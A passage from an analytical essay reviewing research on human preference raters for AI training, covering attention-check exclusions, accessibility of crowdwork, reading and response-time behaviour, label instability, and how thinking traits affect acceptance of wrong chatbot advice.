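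The check also barely changed the pool. Putting the 33 people back would raise the average ADHD score by about 0.4 points, while individuals typically differ from the average by more than 20. A harsher rule, such as one that excludes people after one mistake or removes nearly a third of a sample, could have a larger effect. Siritzky and colleagues suggest that researchers analyse their data with and without the excluded people, which would take little effort and show whether the exclusions matter.

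Evidence from the polling company Gallup points the other way. *The Neurodiverse Survey Experience*, by Jones and Lorenz, compared 1,051 people who reported a neurodivergent condition with 5,254 who did not. The neurodivergent group was less likely to give the same answer to every question in three sets of questions, and about equally likely to in a fourth. But 82% of the sample had a degree, and everyone in it had already completed a Gallup assessment and volunteered for more research, so people who find questionnaires unbearable had probably already dropped out. The study also grouped people with dyslexia, ADHD and autism together, so it can't show whether dyslexic people have more trouble with checks hidden in long text, though that seems likely.

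*The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) describes an "honesty check" that asked participants how much effort and attention they had given the study. Anyone who didn't choose "strongly agree" on both questions failed. A person with ADHD who worked hard, drifted off twice and truthfully chose "agree" would therefore fail, while anyone who falsely chose "strongly agree" both times would pass.

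Other studies have used less strict rules. *The Base Rate Study* recruited more than 2,000 people on Prolific and manually reviewed the timing and answers of anyone who failed a check, because excluding people after a single failure might bias the sample. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which compared how well people and language models track what characters think about each other's thoughts, used no attention checks, citing evidence that they leave too few young and less educated people in a sample. It collected 29,259 responses, enough to absorb a good deal of careless clicking that would distort the results of a study with 40 judges.

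### Speed limits and timers

The limit of 400 words a minute in Liu and colleagues' study is a plausible way to catch people who skip text. It could also remove genuinely fast readers and blind people who use screen readers, which read a page aloud, since experienced users can listen faster than that. Neither this limit nor the minimum viewing times would affect slow readers, but the viewing times might be hard on someone with ADHD, who has to wait after finishing a page. These effects are guesses. Liu and colleagues removed 31 people for either reading too fast or failing the story questions, and the combined total doesn't show how many were removed for speed or what kind of readers they were.

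Time limits can screen out slow readers. The Mechanical Turk study with the honesty check failed people who took less than 70% of the expected time or couldn't finish within a reasonable time. Ordinary tasks on the site have timers too. In a larger survey by Rechkemmer and Yin, 40% of disabled workers had trouble finishing tasks on time more often than "sometimes", and disabled workers reported clearly more difficulty than others did. One worker complained of 25-minute timers on 20-minute jobs, saying "some people read slower". *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk* (Uzor, Jacques and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,000 workers and held follow-up interviews, also found that completion times and presentation often didn't suit disabled workers' needs.

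Flat pay can also screen out slow readers, even when no rule excludes them. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes of work, so a reader who needed twice as long might reasonably choose other work next time.

People who leave by choice are easy to overlook. *The Base Rate Study* rejected 42 submissions, but another 73 people withdrew and 40 didn't finish, so more than twice as many people left as failed the review. Prolific offered the places of those who withdrew to other people until the sample was full. If slow or easily bored readers are more likely to give up, the final sample will include fewer of them, even though it reaches its planned size.

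### Tasks that some people cannot operate

Inaccessible web pages are an obstacle for some disabled people. In *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017) ran an automatic checker on 100 Mechanical Turk surveys, and only two met the most basic level of the international guidelines for accessible websites. The other 98 were potentially inaccessible to blind workers, and 56 of those were also potentially inaccessible to people with limited use of their hands.

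The most common fault was a button or menu without a proper label in the page's code. Where a sighted rater sees "Answer A is better" beside a button, a blind rater's screen reader may announce only "button", so the rater can hear both answers but has no reliable way to record which is better. The researchers also checked 12 transcription tasks by hand and found that five were impossible to complete with only a keyboard.

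The figures are nearly a decade old, and an automatic checker detects possible barriers but doesn't count the people who gave up because of them. Still, newer research tools can also create barriers. De Langis and colleagues blurred all the text on the screen, so participants had to move a mouse over the words to read them. This records reading in unusual detail and might help identify people who hadn't read the answers, but it excludes anyone who can't use a mouse or see the screen. Rechkemmer and Yin made sure their own surveys passed the same checker that Swaminathan and colleagues had used, so a small research team can make an accessible questionnaire.

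### How typical online pools are

Online pools may still include many disabled or neurodivergent people despite these barriers, because online work attracts people who can't easily travel, keep fixed hours or work around others. Several of the workers in Rechkemmer and Yin's survey valued it for those reasons. The available estimates of how common disabled and neurodivergent workers are come from different questions and questionnaires. *Screening Amazon's Mechanical Turk for Adults With ADHD* asked workers about past diagnoses, while *Impaired health-related quality of life, and depressive symptoms*, a comparison study of healthy Danish adults, used a cut-off score on the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale.

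| People | Sample | How researchers identified the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Mechanical Turk workers, 2020 (Rechkemmer and Yin) | 1,097 | Asked whether they had a disability, then which kind | 16.5% had a disability |
| Mechanical Turk workers (*Screening Amazon's Mechanical Turk for Adults With ADHD*) | 6,526 | Reported ADHD diagnoses | Rates consistent with offline samples |
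| Paid Dutch panel, 2025 (Fuermaier and colleagues) | 611 | ADHD Self-Report Scale, five or more symptoms of one type | 18.7% above the threshold |
| Gallup volunteers, 2023 (Jones and Lorenz) | 6,305 | Asked whether anyone had ever identified or diagnosed a condition | 16.5% neurodivergent |
| Healthy Danish adults (*Impaired health-related quality of life, and depressive symptoms*) | 50,937 | ADHD Self-Report Scale, score of 37 or more | 3% above the threshold |

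Fuermaier and colleagues put the worldwide rate of ADHD that persists into adulthood at about 2.6%. The Dutch figure is much higher, probably mostly because the questionnaire, as they warn, flags many people who don't have the condition, so the figure isn't strong evidence that online panels have far more ADHD than the public. The Danish study used a different threshold and chose healthy people. The exclusions in the Dutch study could also have shifted its figure in either direction, because a rule against long runs of identical answers excludes healthy people who truthfully answer "rarely or never" to one symptom after another. The Mechanical Turk study of diagnoses is a better guide, and it suggests that ADHD is about as common there as elsewhere.

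The overall disability rate on Mechanical Turk, 16.5% in Rechkemmer and Yin's survey and 22% in an earlier estimate they cite, is below the 26% they give for American adults. The gap may reflect age as much as exclusion, since their respondents were 37 on average and disability becomes more common later in life. About 8% of all respondents reported depression, "bad nerves" or anxiety, and about 5% reported learning difficulties. Both figures are probably too low, because the survey asked about these conditions only if people had already said they had a disability, and many people with depression wouldn't call it one.

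Autism is harder to estimate from these studies because Gallup combined it with other conditions. Bazelmans (2023) found in *Rates of family history of autism and ADHD varies with recruitment approach* that a family history of autism or ADHD was more common among people recruited through an online pool than among those recruited through university laboratories that study babies. A relative's diagnosis is only an indirect sign of how a participant thinks, but the result is consistent with online recruitment reaching people whom laboratories miss.

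So it would be wrong to assume that raters on Mechanical Turk or Prolific are typical before any screening. However, the figures don't cover Prolific, and they describe who has an account, not who passes a given study's screening.

A small pool of raters can include no one with a given condition by chance, even if nothing screens them out. If 2.6% of adults have ADHD and a developer picks 40 contractors at random, there is about a 35% chance that none of them has it. With 19 judges, as in the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, the chance is about 61%. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each example, an unusually large number, but with 25 randomly chosen raters, about half of the examples would still have no rater with ADHD. To compare raters with and without ADHD, researchers would have to recruit them deliberately.

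## What raters do while they read and choose

A preference label doesn't show how much of the two answers the rater read before choosing. De Langis and colleagues recorded this by blurring the text and having 300 participants uncover it with a mouse. Each participant compared ten pairs of chatbot answers from the "helpful" part of an Anthropic dataset, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, shows where each person read, in what order and for how long.

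The average item had 356 words, with 84 in the prompt and about 136 in each answer. The team left out the longest tenth of the items, so paid raters may face longer texts than these.

### Where raters read and where they stop

In 54% of trials, the rater went back to the prompt or an answer after leaving it. De Langis and colleagues counted a visit only if it lasted at least a second, which excludes a mouse passing over the text. Raters returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected answer in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose. The researchers suspect that this is a final check before submitting. Raters could also be deciding at that point, since the order of reading doesn't show whether they had already made up their minds.

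Raters seldom skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words in answers they rejected and 16 in answers they chose. Omar, who gave up before the warning about cooling rice, was doing something fairly ordinary. Stopping early can be reasonable, since a rater who finds a glaring error in the first sentence has little reason to go on. But a rater might also give up out of tiredness and reject an answer without seeing its best part. Either way, text after the stopping point can't affect the label, so training on such labels probably rewards a good opening more than a good ending.

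Most participants re-read in some of their ten trials, and few did so in all or none. Chance alone would produce much the same pattern, though the researchers take it as a sign of individual differences. If everyone had the same 54% chance of re-reading on each trial, about 95% of people would re-read in three to eight trials out of ten. To show that people have different habits, the researchers would need a wider spread than that, or the same people showing the same habits on another day.

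PreferRead includes each participant's age, race and gender, but no measure of reading speed, attention, thinking style or disability. It provides direct evidence of what raters do while they choose, but it can't show how their behavior varies with those unmeasured traits.

### Reading behaviour and agreement

The three raters who compared each pair of answers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to re-read, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, which happened in about 18% of trials. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315, a difference of about six seconds over two answers of average length. Both groups read almost the same share of the words.

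The published comparison doesn't show that slow readers are less reliable, because it doesn't separate slow people from hard items. Two answers of similar quality could make any rater slow down and could also make raters disagree. PreferRead might make it possible to separate the two effects, since each person read ten items and each item had three readers, although ten items give only a rough idea of someone's usual speed. Even if slow readers did disagree more often, it might be because they had noticed a flaw that others missed.

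Re-reading calls for the same caution. It may improve judgement, or careful people may both re-read and judge well, in which case making everyone re-read would achieve little. To find out, researchers would have to ask a random half of the raters to read both answers again before choosing. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. If a random half of the raters got these questions, researchers could also compare the two groups' labels to see whether finishing the text changes people's choices.

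### Reading time, pay and time limits

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The table applies these figures to three readers who read every word once. It leaves out the tutorial and the time spent choosing.

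| Words a minute | One item of 356 words | Ten items | Pay per hour of reading | Words read in 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.2 minutes | 11.9 minutes | $15.17 | All 356 |
| 238 | 1.5 minutes | 15.0 minutes | $12.03 | All 356 |
| 175 | 2.0 minutes | 20.3 minutes | $8.85 | 262 |

A 90-second limit would give the average reader almost exactly enough time to read the prompt and both answers. The slowest of the three would run out of time 42 words into the second answer. That rater would be comparing all of the first answer with only the first third of the second, and the label would not show that the second answer was left unfinished.

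Real raters probably need longer. Reading speeds in PreferRead work out to 178 to 190 words a minute, near the bottom of Brysbaert's usual range, perhaps because of the mouse, which several participants in a pilot survey complained slowed them down. Instructions also affect reading speed. In a 1931 experiment described by Brysbaert, students read psychology texts at 212 words a minute when told to go as fast as possible, and at 122 when told to read carefully. At 122 words a minute, an average item takes nearly three minutes.

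The range of 175 to 300 words a minute also leaves out many raters. The participants were mostly university students, and Brysbaert included only healthy adults reading in their first language. In one study, students averaged 248 words a minute and people from the wider community averaged 218. Dutch speakers who knew English reasonably well read half a novel in each language and were 17% slower in English. If an average rater slowed by that much, an item would take 1.8 minutes instead of 1.5. Dyslexic readers could be well below 175 words a minute, so the table understates how much a flat fee costs the slowest raters.

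### Quick choices as signs of strong preferences

Some researchers want to use the time a rater takes as extra information about the choice. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person collects evidence until there is enough to decide. A running score starts at zero and moves up with evidence for answer A and down with evidence for B. The rater's preference pushes the score steadily in one direction, while random noise moves it both ways. The rater chooses A when the score reaches an upper threshold, +a, and B when it reaches −a. A strong preference gets the score to a threshold sooner. A more cautious rater has a higher threshold, and so takes longer and makes fewer mistakes.

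Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas. With d for the strength of the preference for A, as before:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a · d))

average decision time = a · tanh(a · d) / d

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. For a rater with no preference, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with consistency b equal to 2a, so we can still estimate only the product of consistency and preference from choices alone, but decision times can separate the two. Ruth, who is careful and has a mild preference, and Omar, who is erratic and has a strong one, each had a 73% chance of picking the same answer, but in this model Ruth would take 16 times as long to decide on average.

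That prediction fits Omar if he is hasty, but not if he loses his place in long text. In the model, a rater is inconsistent because of either a low threshold, which makes choices fast, or a weak preference, which makes them slow. A rater who is slow and inconsistent for another reason, such as trouble reading, therefore appears to have a weak preference.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can reveal the average preference of anonymous raters even when each person makes only one choice, which labels alone can't do. In the invented pool with an intense minority, the labels split almost evenly, but the minority would decide in about 38% less time than the majority, so people who picked B would be about 14% quicker on average than people who picked A. There would be no such gap if all the raters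 preferred A by a negligible amount.

The proof assumes that all raters share one threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also gives every rater the same threshold. If thresholds differ, the estimate by Echenique and colleagues converges to the lowest one in the pool, which they describe as "not harmless". They tested the method on simulated data and on 98 people choosing between money now and money later, but not on people reading a chatbot's answers. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match with the group's average preference, their estimate scored about 0.998, compared with about 0.994 using choices alone.

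People can differ widely even in simple visual judgements that involve no text. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the researchers knew the true difference each time. People's sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. If the least sensitive person got a comparison right 60% of the time, the most sensitive would get it right about 92% of the time. People took an average of 2.2 seconds to respond when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But a single response time gave only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so a developer would need many response times for them to help.

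### How a slow reader can look indifferent

With text, the recorded time also includes reading. Suppose Ruth reads at 300 words a minute and Omar at 175, and both strongly prefer the same answer. Suppose also that, once they have read an average item, deciding takes 18 seconds with a strong preference and 30 seconds with none. (The reading times come from Brysbaert's range, and the decision times are invented.)

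| Rater | Reading | Deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, strong preference | 71 seconds | 18 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Ruth, no preference | 71 seconds | 30 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Omar, strong preference | 122 seconds | 18 seconds | 140 seconds |

Omar takes longer to register a strong preference than Ruth takes to register indifference. Subtracting the same reading time from both doesn't help. If a researcher subtracts 90 seconds, the average reading time, Omar seems to have deliberated for 50 seconds, longer than someone with no preference would, and Ruth's estimated deliberation time is minus one second. A reward model trained on these estimates would give too little weight to the preferences of Omar and other slow readers.

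Echenique and colleagues can estimate and remove a delay that is the same for everyone, but they leave delays that vary between people to future work. Sawarni and colleagues treat the delay as known. They note that researchers often treat it as constant for pictures, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. One of their experiments used pictures. They also assume that raters share the same preferences unless the data describe how the raters differ.

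*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler remedy by comparing each rater only with themselves. It sorts a rater's choices from fastest to slowest and treats the faster ones as stronger preferences, so Omar's usual speed no longer affects how strong his preferences appear. In simulations where some groups of raters were slower than others, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the ordinary method.

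Item length can still distort the method's results. Going from a 200-word item to a 600-word one adds 80 seconds for Ruth and 137 for Omar, so both would seem to care less about the longer item. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore also sorted items into eight groups by length when they tried the method on MultiPref, a set of real preferences from 227 crowdworkers. Response times were still a poor guide to preference strength. The researchers suspect this is because raters also had to record how strong each preference was and give reasons, which took extra time. Agreement between the four raters of each pair worked much better, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points.

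But that alternative can understate the preferences of unusual readers. If Omar strongly prefers short paragraphs and the other three raters mildly prefer dense ones, the disagreement makes his preference look weak. A short reading test at the start of the job would be more useful because it would let a developer estimate each rater's reading time.

### Choices that raters fail to recognise

Raters may not be strongly committed to their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of answers each. After four of the choices, Wu showed each person the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of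 faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

The written reasons are more mixed than one would expect from the headline figure of 91%. In 21% of cases, people defended the swapped answer using details found only in it. In about 35%, their reasons fitted the answer they had really chosen, so they may have remembered it and not looked closely at the screen. In another 36%, the reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer. The swap was also easy to miss because the screen showed only one answer, with no "A" or "B" label to check against.

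Participants had already made their choices when the swap took place, so it couldn't have altered their labels, and the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The result suggests that a rater's later explanation is weak evidence of why they chose an answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the 11 people who caught at least one swap were more attentive or better readers than the rest, because Wu measured neither.

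In a separate experiment without human participants, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing about 16% of the labels for a small model, and 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the chosen answer higher, changed little. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

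The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures give different results. If raters choose A 95% of the time and 16% of the labels are then reversed, A wins about 81% of the comparisons. That cuts the fitted score gap from 2.9 to 1.4, but A still comes out ahead, so a test that only checks which answer scored higher misses the change. The models trained on reversed labels also relied more on length. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no preference, and the small model's scores tended to rise with answer length.

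The damage carried over to the choice of answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. When half the labels were reversed, the picks scored no better than random ones under a model trained on the original labels. The damaged model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so developers who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

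The harm from labeling errors also depends on which pairs they affect. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the model rated the two answers most alike, the gap in scores nearly disappeared. Reversing the 30% where it rated them most different left the gap largely intact. Raters who waver over close pairs would do less harm than Wu's reversals, because they still label many of those pairs correctly.

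### The same comparison three days later

Asking the same people again is a more direct test of how stable labels are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated their judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

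If every comparison were equally hard and raters had to pick one answer, 68% agreement would mean that they pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time. They would choose it twice in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and reject it twice in another 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The real share of labels that go against a rater's usual preference may be lower than the remaining one in five, because raters could also answer "about the same", and switching to that counted as disagreement.

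When people had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again 74% of the time (46 comparisons), and when they had called it slightly better, 59% of the time (29 comparisons). The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, but with so few comparisons, a difference of this size could easily be chance. Even the overall figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the judgements came from ten people.

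The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences. That gives a cleaner test but leaves out the comparisons on which raters are most likely to waver. The repeated judgements also can't show why people changed their minds. They may have read more of an answer the second time, been less tired or had no real preference. The researchers didn't report reading speed or attention for the ten people who came back, so it remains unknown whether slow or easily distracted readers are less consistent over several days.

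## Thinking style, personality and judgements of AI answers

The ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days never took a test of how they think. Other researchers have measured a thinking trait and recorded how people dealt with AI answers, but mostly on questions with a right answer. Such studies can show that a trait helps people catch mistakes, but not which of two correct answers those people would prefer, which is often what a preference label records. There is much less evidence on taste, and the evidence on values comes mostly from research that didn't involve AI.

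### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites four earlier studies in which people with a higher need for cognition relied less on wrong AI advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) estimated the size of the effect in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person answered seven trick problems like those in cognitive reflection tests, and most could open a chatbot beside the problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

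In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They opened the chatbot on just over half the problems and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them.

Shaw and Nave measured traits in standard deviations. A person one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people. On problems where the chatbot was wrong, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.86. That would raise a person's chance of answering correctly from 31.5% to about 46%.

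Much of this advantage may have little to do with judging AI answers. People who enjoy thinking may be better at trick problems, and in this experiment they also opened the chatbot less often. Once they opened it, they weren't clearly less likely to follow a wrong answer. Overseers paid to review a model's output have to look at it, so they would lose any benefit that comes from not opening the chatbot.

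To measure dependence on the chatbot more directly, Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments and compared people's answers when the chatbot was right with their answers when it was wrong. People's odds of answering correctly were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right. The table shows roughly how that ratio changes for someone one standard deviation above average on each trait. The last column covers only cases where people had opened the chatbot and it was wrong.

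| Trait, one standard deviation above average | Odds of a correct answer, chatbot right compared with wrong | Odds of adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 13 times as high | Multiplied by 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence (a two-minute reasoning test) | 11 times as high | Multiplied by 0.37 |
| Trust in AI | 45 times as high | Multiplied by 4.36 |

Trust made far more difference than need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. People who enjoy hard problems still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong. The results for thinking traits were also uneven. In the second experiment, trust clearly predicted whether people followed the chatbot's answer, but need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) similarly found that a favourable attitude to AI predicted whether people chose to use it at all,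 but need for cognition did not.

Task conditions also mattered. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group. A developer could give raters similar feedback on factual questions, but not on comparisons where both answers are acceptable and the choice depends on the rater's taste.

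### Resisting advice and judging it well

Someone who is hard to persuade will reject some good advice along with the bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, argued for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. Across three experiments, each standard deviation increase in need for cognition lowered the chance of persuasion by 3.9 percentage points.

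That figure covers true and false advice together. If enjoying thinking made judges equally less persuaded by both, it would not change their overall accuracy in a consultancy, where the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. They would avoid some errors when the expert was wrong but make as many new ones when the expert was right. Researchers would have to estimate the effect separately for true and false advice to find out whether such judges are more discerning or only more stubborn.

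The estimate is somewhat fragile. Need for cognition was one of ten parts of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, and it stood out from the others only when Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments. Within single experiments, the full questionnaire predicted persuasion weakly and inconsistently. Some of the apparent strength of need for cognition may be due to chance, since it was the strongest of ten parts.

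Feedback had a much larger effect. In one experiment, the adviser was wrong in four conversations and then argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. The adviser persuaded 48% of participants who had received no feedback on the earlier questions and 21% of those who had. This 27-point gap is about seven times the effect of one standard deviation of need for cognition. An oversight experiment that tells judges the right answer after each question could therefore overstate how well overseers perform on the job, if nobody at work tells them when they are wrong. I would worry about this difference in feedback before the judges' thinking style.

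### Catching errors and feeling sure

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 Americans on Prolific to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three had minor errors and three had major ones. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw web search results, and others ran a search themselves.

People with a higher need for cognition gave lower accuracy ratings to answers with major errors, but the trait made no detectable difference to ratings of correct answers or answers with minor errors. Even for major errors, the reported statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.10. An increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition lowered the rating by about a tenth of a point, whereas search results lowered it by nearly four tenths.

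Participants also rated how confident they were in their judgements. People with a higher need for cognition were more confident about every kind of answer, including those with minor errors, which they were no better at catching. Need for cognition had a correlation of about 0.14 with confidence, slightly larger than its correlation with catching major errors. A developer who gave more weight to confident raters would therefore favour people who enjoy thinking, even on comparisons where they judge no better than others.

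A person's view of their own expertise can also change how an AI system affects them. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, while others had an assistant that gave no advice on some of them. Withholding advice made self-described experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make other people less willing. Researchers who recruited mostly self-described experts could therefore recommend a design that works badly for everyone else.

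The advice in that study was always sound, yet the self-described experts accepted less of it as the session went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort these participants spent repeatedly checking the advice against their own judgement. The study measured how participants saw themselves, so they weren't necessarily experts. Their growing resistance to sound advice is another reason not to treat rejection of AI advice as a sign of careful oversight.

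### Making people think first

Designers can try to make people check AI answers when they don't do so by habit. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and co-authors tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a person before they accept an AI recommendation, for example by delaying it. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), the interruptions reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. Buçinca and co-authors also found that the interruptions, though meant to compensate for a lack of reflection, were more helpful to people with a high need for cognition, who already liked to reflect.

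Later work doesn't settle whether that pattern holds. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, some had to imagine a step failing, some did both, and the rest clicked to proceed. The assumptions group judged the plans most accurately in the raw results, but least accurately after the researchers adjusted for traits and tasks.

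This reversal is surprising because the groups were already similar on the measured traits. The effect of the planted errors also reversed. In the raw results, people were less accurate on tasks with planted errors, but in the adjusted results they were more accurate on those tasks. One possible explanation is that correct and incorrect judgements were coded the wrong way round in the adjusted analysis.

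This matters for the trait results because they come from the same adjusted analysis. In that analysis, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were less accurate. People with a higher need for cognition were slightly more accurate, though not clearly so. If the coding was reversed, both findings point the other way. Until someone checks the coding, I wouldn't use this experiment as evidence for or against either trait.

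In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) compared two forms of AI advice. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal social media posts and choose the law that each post broke. One AI assistant recommended a single law and explained why, while another gave arguments for and against several. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 74% of people with the second assistant still chose correctly, compared with 46% with the first.

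Adjusting for need for cognition and other traits barely changed that result. Random assignment had already given the two groups similar levels of need for cognition on average, so the adjustment had little to correct and doesn't show whether the trait matters. A more useful test would compare how much the balanced arguments help people with a low or high need for cognition. Many studies collect the data for that comparison but use the trait only as a control.

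### Testing workers' attention and memory

Questionnaires record how people say they like to think, whereas short cognitive tests measure how well they perform. In *CrowdCog* (2020), Hettiachchi and co-authors gave Mechanical Turk workers online tests of skills such as working memory and the ability to ignore distractions. They used the scores to match workers to jobs such as counting objects, transcribing text and classifying the sentiment of a passage. Workers did better on matched jobs than on randomly assigned ones.

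This is good evidence that cognitive tests can predict labelling accuracy, at least for small tasks that researchers can mark. Comparing two long chatbot answers probably draws on some of the same skills, since a rater has to remember the first answer while reading the second. A developer could check this by giving raters cognitive tests, then asking them to compare pairs of answers in which one contains a planted error.

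Using the same tests to choose raters for matters of taste would be harder to justify. It could exclude careful people who want a different kind of answer, such as one that repeats its main point at the end. Hiring raters for their agreement with an examiner could have the same effect.

### Personality types and favourite models

Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Matters*, come closest to testing whether a trait predicts which AI people prefer. They sorted 32 university students into four groups with the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a questionnaire based on the Myers-Briggs personality types. "Rationals" are supposed to be analytical, "Idealists" imaginative and led by their values, "Guardians" responsible and "Artisans" adaptable. In each group of eight, four students used GPT-4 and four used Claude 3.5, without knowing which. All of them used the model to analyse a table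 of loans, write poems, improve an email and identify a lost city from clues, then rated its helpfulness on each task from 1 to 5.

| Group | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationals | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| Idealists | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.44 |
| All students | 3.87 | 3.85 | Almost none |

Those differences would be very large if they held up. But with four people on each side, and assuming one average rating per student, a difference has to reach about 1.7 standard deviations to pass the usual significance test. If personality made no difference, at least one of the four groups would still show a gap of 1.3 standard deviations or more in about 38% of such studies, and two groups would in about 7%. So the result is worth following up, but it is weak evidence that Rationals in general prefer GPT-4.

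Each student in the study used only one model, so nobody chose between them. A group's "preference" is therefore a difference between the ratings of two sets of four people, who may have differed in their standards or their skill with chatbots. Skill could matter a good deal, because two of the tasks had right answers. On the loan task, students who wrote shorter prompts were more likely to get a correct answer. A student may have rated the model highly on that task because it got the sums right for them, with personality playing no part.

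Sorting people into personality types adds another problem. Most people fall in the middle on personality traits, so a questionnaire can put two similar people in different groups. Yunusov and colleagues acknowledge that personality is a spectrum and that the Big Five, the standard set of five continuous traits, may be more precise. They chose types because types are easier to balance in a small sample. A larger study could use continuous scores and have each person compare both models' answers to the same prompts.

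Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, is a much larger source of votes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the models separately for each of 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes there. On average, the correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04. The researchers take this as evidence that people's preferences differ greatly, but noise can easily be mistaken for differences in taste.

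Some of that disagreement must come from having so few votes. The data cover 20 models, and the average user submitted 59 different queries, enough to see each model about six times. Suppose all users had the same preferences, and one model had a 60% chance of winning each of its comparisons while another had a 40% chance. With six comparisons each, the better model would win no more often than the other for about a third of users. Ranking the models from the same votes with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts scores gradually after each vote, gave an average correlation of 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry picks up individual tastes that Elo averages out, but it may also pick up more noise.

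Researchers could test whether differences between Chatbot Arena users' rankings are stable or just noise by splitting each person's votes in half and checking whether the halves produce similar rankings. Even a stable difference wouldn't reveal its cause, because the users didn't take trait tests. They also asked about different subjects, and a model that is good at code may be bad at poetry.

To study directly how thinking style relates to taste, researchers would give raters a trait questionnaire and pairs of answers that are equally correct but differ in length or layout. They would need about 780 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, like the one Nahar and colleagues found for major errors. With 300 raters, the number in PreferRead, they would have that chance only if the correlation were about 0.16 or more.

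### Reflection and moral choices

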